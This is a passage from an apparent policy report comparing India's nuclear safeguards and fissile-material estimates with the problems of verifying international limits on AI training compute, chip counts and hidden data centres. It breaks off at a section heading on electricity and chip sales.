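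The rule that keeps a whole blend under safeguards carries over best. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at a declared site, and an intelligence service then adapts a copy with 10²⁴ FLOP of further training on secret data. About 99 per cent of the computing came from the declared site. An agreement could keep the adapted model, and anything developed from it, subject to the rules, just as India's agreement covers later generations of plutonium. The state's duty would then be clear, but inspectors could not check compliance because they would have no access to the site where the adaptation happened.

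The importance of stopping model weights from being copied to excluded sites depends on what the agreement restricts. A ban on military use would be very easy to evade by copying. If the agreement only limits how much computing goes into each model, a copy of a compliant model is still compliant, but an excluded site could train it further. For example, a declared site could stop at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and an excluded site with 100,000 H100s could start from the copied weights and double that total in a month. Inspectors would correctly find that the declared site had kept to the limit, even though the final model exceeded it.

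Inspectors can still watch the ways out of a declared site. They can search for drives at the door and monitor the cables, as Cankaya and colleagues proposed. They can also limit how much data leaves. Suppose a site sends its users 800 gigabytes of text a day. An operator who hid pieces of a two-terabyte model in 1 per cent of that traffic would need 250 days to send it all out. Compressing the model to a quarter of its size would cut this to about 62 days. Inspectors who checked the traffic at random over that time would have many chances to find a piece.

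Commercial practice makes such limits harder to maintain, however. Companies copy their models to many data centres to serve customers quickly, and each of those sites would need the same controls. If a company publishes its weights for anyone to download, controls at these sites can no longer limit who has them.

### Outputs, research findings and staff

Developers at an excluded site can train a model to imitate a declared model's answers, a method called distillation, without having the declared model's weights. Ten billion tokens (word fragments) come to about 40 gigabytes of text, or 2 per cent of the size of the two-terabyte model. The developers might not even need help from inside the declared site, because they could open an account and buy the answers.

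An inspector couldn't use token counts to judge how much the excluded model had gained from a declared site's data. A few million worked solutions to hard problems may improve a model more than a far larger amount of ordinary web text. A rule that placed 20 per cent of a model under inspection because 20 per cent of its training data came from a declared site would therefore measure the wrong thing, and it would be impossible to carry out.

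Inspectors could check the sales records instead. Rules could require a site to name every customer that buys more than a set number of tokens and to flag accounts that send long runs of similar questions. Inspectors could then ask who is behind an account and what it is for. A determined buyer would spread the purchases over hundreds of accounts, so this check would mainly catch careless buyers and make evasion harder for the rest.

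Research findings are even harder to control. Suppose researchers at a declared site discover a training method that needs half as much computing for the same result. Once staff at the excluded sites learn of it, those sites' 300,000 H100-equivalents can do work that used to take 600,000. One person can explain the method to another in an afternoon, without moving any chips or files.

India's agreement offers no model for controlling the movement of knowledge. It covers only facilities, nuclear and non-nuclear material, equipment and components, and nothing in the text stops an engineer from working at a listed reactor one year and in the weapons programme the next. This gap is tolerable for nuclear weapons, since an engineer who knows how to make plutonium still needs a reactor, fuel and time. It is more serious in AI, where a better training method can partly substitute for chips.

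Evaluators based inside a company, as Amodei proposed, could at least learn which methods its researchers have found. They could then estimate what an excluded site might achieve with those methods and its known number of chips. They would have to either pass on some of the company's most valuable secrets or publish only a rough figure for the gain in efficiency.

An agreement could also require companies to register employees who work at both declared and excluded sites, or require employees to wait some months before moving from one kind of site to the other. Inspectors could compare the register with payrolls and entry records at the declared site, but they would have to trust the state about who works at the excluded one. A long wait might also keep safety specialists away from the military systems that most need them.

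Remote access leaves better evidence. If staff at an excluded site log in to a declared cluster to run experiments, the jobs use inspected chips and should appear in the run logs. Inspectors can ask for a list of every account on the cluster, with its owner and the networks it connects from, and look for chip-hours they can't match to a declared project.

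## Measuring the capacity left outside inspection

Controls on transfers do little good if the excluded sites can already do the forbidden work with their own equipment. India publishes no figures for its stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, so outside analysts estimate them from each plant's size, the years it has run and the fuel it uses.

### Plutonium and enriched uranium outside inspection

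The eight power reactors that India left off its list in 2006 had a combined capacity of 2,350 megawatts. In 2014 the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimated that they could produce about 1,250 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year. Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, had put the figure at 1,140 kilograms.

Rajaraman calculates plutonium production from the heat the reactors release. They turn about 29 per cent of their heat into electricity, so they release about 8,100 megawatts of heat at full power. If they run 70 per cent of the time, that comes to about 2.07 million megawatt-days a year. Each megawatt-day leaves about 0.55 grams of plutonium in the fuel, which gives 1,140 kilograms a year. Assuming that the reactors run 77 per cent of the time would give the IPFM's figure.

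Reactor-grade plutonium is a poor bomb material because its heavier isotopes give off heat and radiation and can start the chain reaction too early. Rajaraman still counted it as weapon-usable, since designers could make it work with added care and some loss of explosive power. At 8 kilograms per bomb, 1,250 kilograms a year would make about 150 bombs.

Reprocessing is probably the bottleneck. The eight reactors discharge about 300 tonnes of spent fuel a year. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, lists three Indian plants that can each process 100 tonnes a year and a military plant that can process 50. Rajaraman noted reports that the older plants ran far below capacity. If the three larger plants ran at half capacity on fuel from the eight reactors alone, they would separate about 570 kilograms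 of plutonium a year.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had 11 tonnes, plus or minus 6, of separated reactor-grade plutonium outside inspection at the start of 2025. Dawn reported that Ahmed's 2017 paper put this reserve at 5.1 tonnes. Kristensen and Korda class the plutonium as not directly available for weapons, because India intends it as breeder fuel, while IPFM's *Countries* describes it as a strategic stockpile that could help produce more uninspected plutonium.

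India makes its weapon-grade plutonium mainly in Dhruva, a reactor near Mumbai that produces 100 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Rajaraman estimated that it makes about 23 kilograms of plutonium a year. India shut down the older CIRUS reactor in 2010, as it had promised in the Separation Plan, but it reportedly plans another 100-megawatt reactor at Vizag, on the east coast, according to the IPFM.

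Power reactors may have contributed too. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) judged that they supplied a smaller amount of India's weapons plutonium. In 2006 a journalist asked Kakodkar, the atomic energy chief, whether the weapons programme needed capacity from civilian reactors in addition to CIRUS and Dhruva. He said yes, and added, "Not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors." This is the best public evidence that India kept the eight reactors off the list partly for their plutonium.

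India's enriched uranium is mostly for submarines. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had 6.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, give or take 2.4 tonnes, all of it outside inspection. They assume it is enriched to 30 per cent, which suits a naval reactor but is too low for a practical bomb. The centrifuge plant at Rattehalli, in southern India, has a capacity of 17,000 to 31,000 separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. In 2008 Rajaraman cited lower estimates of about 4,500 and 9,600 units.

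By Rajaraman's figures, producing a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200 separative work units. If India rearranged the centrifuges to do this, the plant could make 85 to 155 kilograms a year, enough for three to five bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each. Starting from uranium already enriched to 30 per cent would be much quicker but would use up submarine fuel.

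India also plans a civilian enrichment plant at Chitradurga, in the same region. Wadhwa (2026) wrote that India must first decide on safeguards if it wants to produce fuel enriched to higher levels for advanced reactors, because its enrichment expertise is on the uninspected side. A government whose best AI engineers worked only at excluded sites would face a similar problem.

### The fast breeder reactor

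The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam could change these estimates more than any other plant. Its core holds about 1.9 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, surrounded by blankets of depleted uranium. Neutrons from the core turn some of the blankets' uranium into plutonium that is nearly 95 per cent fissile. The IPFM estimated that the blankets could produce up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, about six times what Dhruva makes.

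The reactor is designed to produce only about 5 per cent more plutonium than it consumes. If India took the blanket plutonium for weapons, it would have to replace it with roughly the same amount of reactor-grade plutonium in the core. The breeder would in effect exchange reactor-grade plutonium for plutonium better suited to weapons, and a reserve of 11 tonnes could supply it for decades.

Rajaraman forecast that weapon-grade production would rise from 32 to 167 kilograms a year once the breeder was fully running, in 2011 at the earliest. Instead, production probably fell, because CIRUS closed and the breeder was more than 15 years late. The breeder achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026 (India's Department of Atomic Energy, *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality*, 2026). By then its estimated cost had risen from 34.9 billion to 81.8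 billion rupees (IPFM, *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality*, 2026).

The plant that will reprocess the breeder's fuel is also late. India planned to have it ready in 2014 and now expects to commission it in December 2029. Unless India reprocesses the blankets elsewhere, they are unlikely to add much to its weapons material before 2030.

The start-up also supports India's long-standing civilian explanation for the reserve, which is that it separated the plutonium to fuel breeders. South Asian Voices (2026) noted that India could now begin to use the material that way. Since inspectors have no access to the reactor, outsiders can't tell whether the blanket plutonium will go into new fuel or weapons.

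### The share under inspection

Defenders of the Separation Plan point to the share of reactor capacity under inspection. India's Ministry of External Affairs said in 2006 that the share of thermal power capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 per cent by 2014. The 14 reactors India offered for safeguards made up 4,380 of a planned 6,730 megawatts, or 65 per cent. These figures exclude the breeder reactor.

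Ramakumar, the retired nuclear official, later wrote that more than 76 per cent of nuclear generation was under safeguards. The figure seems to include reactors that were still under construction. By May 2018 India had listed four unfinished reactors totalling 3,400 megawatts. Adding these to the 4,380 megawatts already operating under safeguards gives 7,780 megawatts, or 76 per cent of the total including the eight uninspected reactors. Without the unfinished reactors, the share was about 65 per cent.

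According to the Central Electricity Authority's *Workshop on the SHANTI Act, 2025* (2026), the authority's chairperson put India's total nuclear capacity at 8.8 gigawatts in April 2026. The eight uninspected reactors now account for 2.4 gigawatts of this, because engineers have restored two of them to full power. That leaves about 73 per cent under inspection. Including the 0.5-gigawatt breeder would lower the share to 69 per cent.

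Measured by weapons-usable material, the share is far smaller.

| Measure | Under inspection | Outside inspection | Inspected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary power reactors, April 2026 | 6.4 GW | 2.4 GW | 73% |
| Separated plutonium, start of 2025 | 0.4 tonnes | 11.7 tonnes | 3% |
| Highly enriched uranium, start of 2025 | None | 6.1 tonnes | 0% |

The plutonium figure makes inspection look somewhat worse than it is, because most of the plutonium from inspected reactors is still in spent fuel that inspectors also monitor. But the capacity figure leaves out Dhruva, the reactor that matters most to the weapons programme, because it generates no electricity.

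The plan reduced how much plutonium India could produce outside inspection. Rajaraman calculated that without it, 16 uninspected reactors would have produced about 2 tonnes a year from 2009. With it, production was to fall to 1.14 tonnes a year after 2014. However, listing a reactor does not affect the plutonium it has already produced. Rajaraman's lecture slides, *The India-US Nuclear Deal and its Implications for Indian Nuclear Capability*, projected that six of the reactors due for listing between 2010 and 2014 would produce another 4.3 tonnes before they were listed.

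The inspected share has risen since 2014 because India has built new reactors and listed them for inspection, while the same eight remain uninspected. In March 2026 India began building two 700-megawatt reactors at Kaiga, beside four of those eight. If it keeps both off the list, uninspected capacity will rise from 2.4 to 3.8 gigawatts.

### Imported uranium and India's weapons

Critics of the nuclear deal argued that imported uranium would help India's weapons programme even if all of it stayed in inspected reactors, because it would free India's own uranium for bombs. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) estimated how much extra weapon-grade plutonium the imports would make possible. Rajaraman, one of the four co-authors, presented the main numbers in slides.

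Indian mines then produced about 300 tonnes of uranium a year, while the country's reactors would soon need about 675 tonnes. New mines might raise production to 450 to 500 tonnes. If imports fuelled the inspected reactors, India would have 75 to 120 tonnes a year left after supplying Dhruva and the eight uninspected power reactors.

A 220-megawatt reactor normally uses about 32 tonnes of uranium a year. To make weapon-grade plutonium, its operator would remove the fuel after one-seventh of the usual exposure and would need 222 tonnes a year. India could save about 60 tonnes of this by reusing the lightly irradiated uranium in its other reactors. A surplus of 120 tonnes would almost cover the rest of the extra demand, and the reactor could make about 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

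Without imports, India would have to take the additional 190 tonnes of uranium from other power stations, which would idle six reactors of the same size if no fuel were reused. Imports would let those six run on foreign uranium. The deal therefore reduced the electricity India would lose to weapons production, though it gave India no uranium that it could lawfully put into a weapons reactor.

In *Atoms for War?*, Tellis (2006), a Carnegie Endowment analyst who supported the deal, gave the fullest reply. He argued that India had enough uranium of its own, with known reserves of 78,000 tonnes. Fuelling every reactor for the rest of its life would take at most about 35,700 tonnes, even with a quarter of the core in each of the eight uninspected reactors producing weapons material. India's uranium shortage came from too few mines and mills, which it was already expanding.

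Tellis also pointed out that India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, far less than it could. Almost any trade frees some resources for other uses. Foreign oil or cleaner coal technology, for example, would also reduce India's need to burn uranium for electricity, yet nobody argued that selling them would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Rajaraman, too, doubted that India would use the option. Dhruva needs little uranium, and the breeder's blankets use depleted uranium, which India has plenty of, so the forecast rise in plutonium production to 167 kilograms a year did not depend on imports. Making weapons plutonium in a power reactor would require much faster refuelling than its equipment allowed. If India wanted still more plutonium, Rajaraman thought it would do better to build another breeder or production reactor and leave it off the list.

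Tellis's argument about reserves is convincing over several decades but weaker for the years when India was short of fuel. An article published by the Arms Control Association and based on interviews in India concluded that without the deal, the government would face painful choices between energy and weapons. Reactors ran below capacity between 2008 and 2010 for lack of uranium, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*. By July 2017 the 14 inspected reactors were running on imported uranium and the eight uninspected ones on domestic uranium, all at or near full capacity. Imports had therefore freed domestic uranium for the uninspected reactors, as the critics had predicted.

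There is much less evidence that India used this capacity for weapons. The institute's 2019 yearbook, which NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* cites, put the stock of weapon-grade plutonium at 0.58 tonnes. Kristensen and Korda put it at 0.73 tonnes at the start of 2025. Dhruva alone would produce about enough to account for this increase of 150 kilograms over roughly six years. A power reactor making 200 kilograms a year since 2014 would have added about 2 tonnes. It would also have discharged 222 tonnes of spent fuel a year, a heavy load for India's reprocessing plants.

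This evidence is partly circular, because analysts calculate the stock from assumptions about which reactors India uses for weapons. The warhead estimates are also a reason for some caution. They rose from 130–140 in the 2019 yearbook to about 190 in 2026, as ThePrint reported, but 0.73 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for only 146 warheads at the 5 kilograms each that Rajaraman assumed. India may use less plutonium per warhead, or the estimates of its plutonium or warheads may be wrong.

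### How licensed chips could free other chips

Suppose the ten-site state described earlier, with 700,000 H100-equivalents open to inspectors and 300,000 excluded, buys another 100,000 chips abroad. The seller's government licenses them on condition that they go to a declared site. At one excluded site, a company serves ordinary customers and also has a defence contract. The state moves the ordinary customers onto the new chips, which frees the excluded site's 100,000 chips for military work.

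Inspectors would find every licensed chip in place and doing permitted work. The inspected share would rise from 70 to 73 per cent, with 800,000 of 1,100,000 H100-equivalents open to inspection. But the army could have almost 100,000 more chips than before.

Chips would free capacity for longer than uranium does. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can end the benefit by stopping deliveries if relations worsen, whereas chips keep working for years after the sale. A company can also move customers' workloads between sites without moving any hardware.

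The effect depends on how scarce chips are, as Tellis argued about uranium. A state that could make or buy as many chips as it wanted would gain little from a licensed shipment. China may be closer to a severe shortage. Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, reports in *Our latest work* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This gap suggests that a large foreign shipment could free a good deal of Chinese capacity, though comparing two sites can't show how severe the national shortage is.

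For each shipment, a supplier could require the state to open an equal amount of existing capacity to inspectors. In the example, the state would have to open the old 100,000-chip site before receiving the new chips, and excluded capacity would fall to 200,000 chips. A ceiling on excluded capacity would be easier to negotiate, but it wouldn't stop the state from moving civilian work out of excluded sites. Governments that accepted a ceiling should assume that all the chips under it may be used for military work.

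### What 300,000 excluded chips can do

An H100's top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run achieves 35 per cent of that, slightly below the rate used in earlier examples, the 300,000 excluded H100-equivalents do about 1.05 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second.

In 90 days the three sites would do 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for eight runs at California's threshold of 10²⁶. Working together, they could finish one such run in about 11 days, though splitting a run between sites usually wastes some time on communication. If the fraction fell to 25 per cent, the run would take about 15 days, and the extra time would hardly matter to a government.

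A state could therefore claim that inspectors see 70 per cent of its computing, almost the same as India's share of reactor capacity, and still have more than enough uninspected computing for a forbidden training run. If it then added a million chips at declared sites, the inspected share would rise to 85 per cent, but the excluded sites would be as capable as before. Other governments would learn more by comparing the total computing at excluded sites with the amount needed for the run they want to prevent.

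That size changes quickly. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The excluded sites could match it in 55 days. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the excluded sites would need about 18 months to match one.

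Excluding 300,000 chips would therefore let this state secretly train a 2025-scale model, but probably not keep up with the largest developers. Its lag behind them would offer some reassurance if the parties to the agreement are worried about who has the most capable model, but little if they want to prevent any new model above a fixed level of danger.

### How accurate a chip count must be

About 36,700 chips, or 3.7 per cent of the ten-site state's total, could complete a 10²⁶ run in 90 days. If the other parties underestimated that total by 5 per cent, they would overlook 50,000 chips, more than enough for the run.

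A developer willing to train for longer would need even fewer chips. Longer training runs already account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's data.

| Length of run | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of 1,000,000 | Chips for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 110,000 | 11% | 551,000 | 55% |
| 90 days | 36,700 | 3.7% | 184,000 | 18% |
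| 180 days | 18,400 | 1.8% | 91,900 | 9.2% |
| 365 days | 9,100 | 0.9% | 45,300 | 4.5% |

Given a year, 50,000 missing chips could train even a model on the scale of Grok 4. The delay would be a disadvantage, since competitors would get newer chips and better methods in the meantime. But to rule out a 10²⁶ FLOP training run over a whole year, the chip count must be accurate to within 0.9 per cent.

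Estimates of India's uninspected stocks are far less accurate than that. The uncertainty is 23 per cent for weapon-grade plutonium, 39 per cent for highly enriched uranium and 55 per cent for separated reactor-grade plutonium. An error of 23 per cent in a count of 1,000,000 chips would be 230,000 chips, enough to complete six simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 90 days.

Chips should be easier to count, since a few companies design most of them and keep sales records. Even so, analysts know much more about how many chips exist than about where they are. *Largest AI Data Center* puts worldwide sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Its dataset locates 5.2 million of them, or 26 per cent, in data centres operating by 31 March 2026. The dataset concentrates on the largest sites, so the other 15 million aren't necessarily secret, but they amount to fifteen times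 the ten-site state's entire stock.

Public estimates classify chips mainly by company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes trackers that estimate who owns AI chips and how much computing power five leading developers use. An agreement between governments would need totals for each country, including chips that foreign companies own there.

Monitoring only the leading developers would miss most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had between 20 and 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the AI laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15 per cent. More than half of the world's AI compute was doing other work, such as recommending videos or serving cloud customers. An owner could switch some of those chips to training a large model.

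Chip stocks also grow so fast that an accurate count is soon out of date. Epoch AI calculated that if chips take six months to go from sale to operation, about 12 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Those would be the chips sold by the middle of the year. By the end of the year 20.2 million had been sold, which suggests that cumulative sales grew by about two-thirds in six months. At that pace, a national count would be 5 per cent too low after 17 days. Inspectors would need to learn of new chips when they arrive, because an annual census would miss enough chips for many large training runs.

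The parties would also have to agree on how to convert different chips into H100-equivalents. *Largest AI Data Center* compares chips by their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a different index for running finished models, which also includes memory and communication between chips. A chip could score well on one measure and poorly on the other. If two governments' conversions of a stock of 1,000,000 differed by 4 per cent, the gap would be larger than the 36,700 chips needed for a 90-day run, even if both had counted every chip correctly.

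## Looking for hidden sites

Estimates of India's uninspected stocks start from plants that outsiders already know about. In June 2014 Robert Kelley and Brian Cloughley, writing for the defence publisher IHS Jane's, reported a possible new plant near Mysore, in southern India, that appeared to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment centrifuges. The legal blog post *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?*, on Arms Control Law, quotes their conclusion that India had not declared its enrichment plant there but was still "formally in compliance with its international commitments".

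An undeclared enrichment plant would be a breach in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In India, such a plant would be a breach only if it held safeguarded material that India had moved there without notice. To detect this, inspectors would first have to discover that the material was missing from a listed site.

Special inspections don't help find hidden sites, because paragraph 55 limits what inspectors may visit to "items subject to this Agreement". An unlisted plant running on India's own uranium isn't such an item. Inspectors couldn't visit it even if a satellite photograph of it seemed to be the kind of unforeseen circumstance that allows a special inspection under paragraph 63.

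Comprehensive agreements also differ from India's on undeclared sites. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that special inspections under comprehensive agreements could include such sites. A year later the Agency asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea never let the inspectors in, but its refusal allowed the Board to find the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. India could refuse a similar request without breaching its agreement.

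### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement. Inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found no diversion. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and within months they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme.

Iraq had relied mainly on calutrons, machines that use a magnetic field to separate beams of uranium atoms by weight. It had installed some at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building a second plant at Ash Sharqat. Some of the research had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine reason to enter. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site near Fallujah.

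Western intelligence agencies had satellite photographs of Tarmiya before the war but had not recognised it as an enrichment plant. Most experts thought calutrons were obsolete, so analysts weren't looking for them. Information from an Iraqi defector helped the inspectors work out what they were seeing.

The inspectors' earlier findings about the declared fuel had been largely correct, but they had little bearing on whether Iraq was trying to build a bomb. The IAEA's member states responded with the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it must report on activities that an inspector counting nuclear material would never see, such as uranium mining, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. The state must also describe every building on a nuclear site, which would have covered the ones at Tuwaitha.

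Inspectors can check these reports by visiting, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. Dust from a wall can contain particles of enriched uranium years after the equipment is removed. The state may cover sensitive equipment. If it can't admit inspectors to a place outside its declared sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way, for instance at a neighbouring location. These powers are weaker than those inspectors had in Iraq, but they let inspectors follow up a suspicion without accusing anyone.

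### India's Additional Protocol

India's Additional Protocol took effect on 25 July 2014. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counted 30 specific reporting duties in the model version and apparently only one new duty in India's. India must report exports of more than 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium a year to states without nuclear weapons. India imports uranium, so it will seldom have anything to report. Any report it did make would help the IAEA follow material in the buyer's country but would not reveal a hidden plant in India.

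| | Model Additional Protocol | India's Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 30 specific duties | Large exports of uranium and thorium |
| Access beyond declared facilities | Yes, on short notice and with some limits | None |
| Simpler visas and appointment of inspectors | Yes | Yes |
| Communications for inspectors | Yes | Yes |

The IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014) mentions only the provisions on information, inspectors, visas and communications. When the Board approved the text in 2009, however, World Nuclear News' *Additional Protocol for India* had reported that inspectors would be able to make short-notice checks anywhere in the country.

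American diplomats in Vienna reported in a cable of 27 February 2009, which WikiLeaks later published, that India's draft Additional Protocol did not go even as far as those of Russia and China, the weakest among the recognised nuclear powers. IAEA staff feared that it would set a bad precedent for Pakistan and Brazil. They told the Americans that India had removed much of what the agency had proposed, and that they felt they had wasted their time. One senior IAEA official, Vilmos Cserveny, conceded that some would call it a "Mickey Mouse Additional Protocol", but saw it as a further step in bringing India into the non-proliferation mainstream.

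The Indian defence is that the model protocol was never meant for a country like India. Sethi, an analyst at an Indian defence research centre, argued in *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol* that India's protocol suited its circumstances as a nuclear-armed state, and that the recognised nuclear powers also exclude sites on grounds of national security. Sethi added that multiple-entry visas would make surprise inspections easier, and that the IAEA could leave monitoring equipment running at civilian sites. Sethi said the plant near Mysore was "not covert" because people had known for decades that it made submarine fuel, and called the Jane's report mischievous because it appeared just before the Nuclear Suppliers Group discussed admitting India.

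A reader of the Arms Control Law post argued that the model protocol is meant to detect undeclared material in states that must declare everything, and that this goal has no meaning in a state that may lawfully keep material outside safeguards. Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who had worked in Iraq, replied that the Agency did the world a disservice by letting people think it had gained power in India.

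The two arguments are compatible. India's protocol breaks no rule and makes inspections at listed sites somewhat easier, but it gives the IAEA no means of looking for anything else. Giving India the full model protocol would not have solved the problem either, because inspectors who found an unknown plant would still have needed to show that it broke a rule.

### Telling an enemy where the sites are

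India does disclose the locations of its nuclear plants to one country, Pakistan. Under an agreement signed in December 1988, the two countries promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them, with latitude and longitude, every 1 January. The first exchange was in 1992, and by January 2025 they had exchanged lists for 34 consecutive years, through a war in 1999 and a military standoff in 2001 and 2002.

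The agreement covers enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as reactors, with no exception for military ones. India should therefore be giving Pakistan the coordinates of plants it won't open to the IAEA. Neither side may inspect the other's sites, and neither publishes its list. After the first exchange, press reports indicated that each government believed the other had left out an enrichment plant, and the agreement gave them no way to settle the dispute.

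An AI agreement could use the same incentive. If governments promised not to sabotage or attack registered data centres, a hidden one would not be protected. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear facilities even though they have fought each other, which weakens the objection that a register would be a list of targets. Baker and colleagues pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear bases were. Without inspections, though, a state would have to use its own means to find any site the other side left off its list.

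### What satellites can see

AI chips give off so much heat that a large site usually needs cooling equipment outside the building, on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation as further signs that help to distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

These signs are weaker at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders could still find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, if the owners did not try to hide them. Such a site fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

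Whether a small site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Some proposals for AI treaties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while others would set the limit at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a site would take to complete training runs of different sizes, assuming each chip does 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
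|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 8 hours | 33 days | 11 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 33 days | 9 years | 91 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 11 months | 91 years | 906 years |

Exceeding a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would require a site that is hard to hide. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator could exceed it within a year using a cluster in a shipping container, which could not be detected by satellite.

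The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concluded that ordinary satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding unknown sites, even large ones, because the buildings can look too generic. The pictures work better for following construction at known sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

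The developer of a data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Satellite images can therefore reveal a false statement about a declared site, which is useful even if they miss a hidden one.

Public researchers have become much better at locating data centres. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's database covered 15 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide in November 2025. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage of deployed capacity at 46 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. But its researchers mostly start from news reports, company announcements and building permits, which a government could suppress,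 so a hidden site's chance of discovery is probably well below 46 per cent.

An owner could also choose a building that shows few outward signs of its use. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged the seabed a less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary factory building, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

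Heat is another clue because, as Scher and Thiergart noted, a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night, unlike most buildings. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images that show objects about 3.5 metres across. Nobody has published a test of how well its images can be used to distinguish AI sites from other steady sources of heat, such as factories that run all night. Scher and Thiergart also judged that satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

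### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, published in November 2026, shows how much analysts can learn about a site whose owner says little about its capacity. It traces the construction of Huawei's campus at Horinger from October 2023, when workers began clearing land after an official ceremony. The first AI building was running by June 2025, about 20 months later, so anyone watching the area would have had well over a year's warning.

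In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) summarize how they found the AI buildings. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two, so they ruled it out as a likely site for powerful AI chips. They then counted and measured the cooling units on four buildings in the other zones and estimated that the units could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

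In satellite images, water vapour above the towers and coloured smears around the fans suggest that a building is in use. The smears appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, while the fan blades are moving. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.

Cottier and Bye then estimated the number of chips, using Huawei's estimated sales and a four-month delay for installation to work out which chips the buildings probably contained. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

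That range is 105,000 H100-equivalents wide, almost three times the 36,700 needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days, and it is for a single site that nobody was hiding. Satellite pictures can show that a large AI data centre exists and roughly when it started up, but inspectors would have to go inside to count its chips accurately.

Sites that use Huawei's chips are easier to find because the chips are less efficient. The running buildings have about 170 megawatts of capacity for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice the figure for a site using H100s. If satellites can spot most sites above 10 megawatts, they could spot one using Huawei's chips at about 4,800 H100-equivalents, compared with 10,000 for one using H100s. This advantage will shrink as Chinese chips become more efficient.

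### Electricity, money and chip sales

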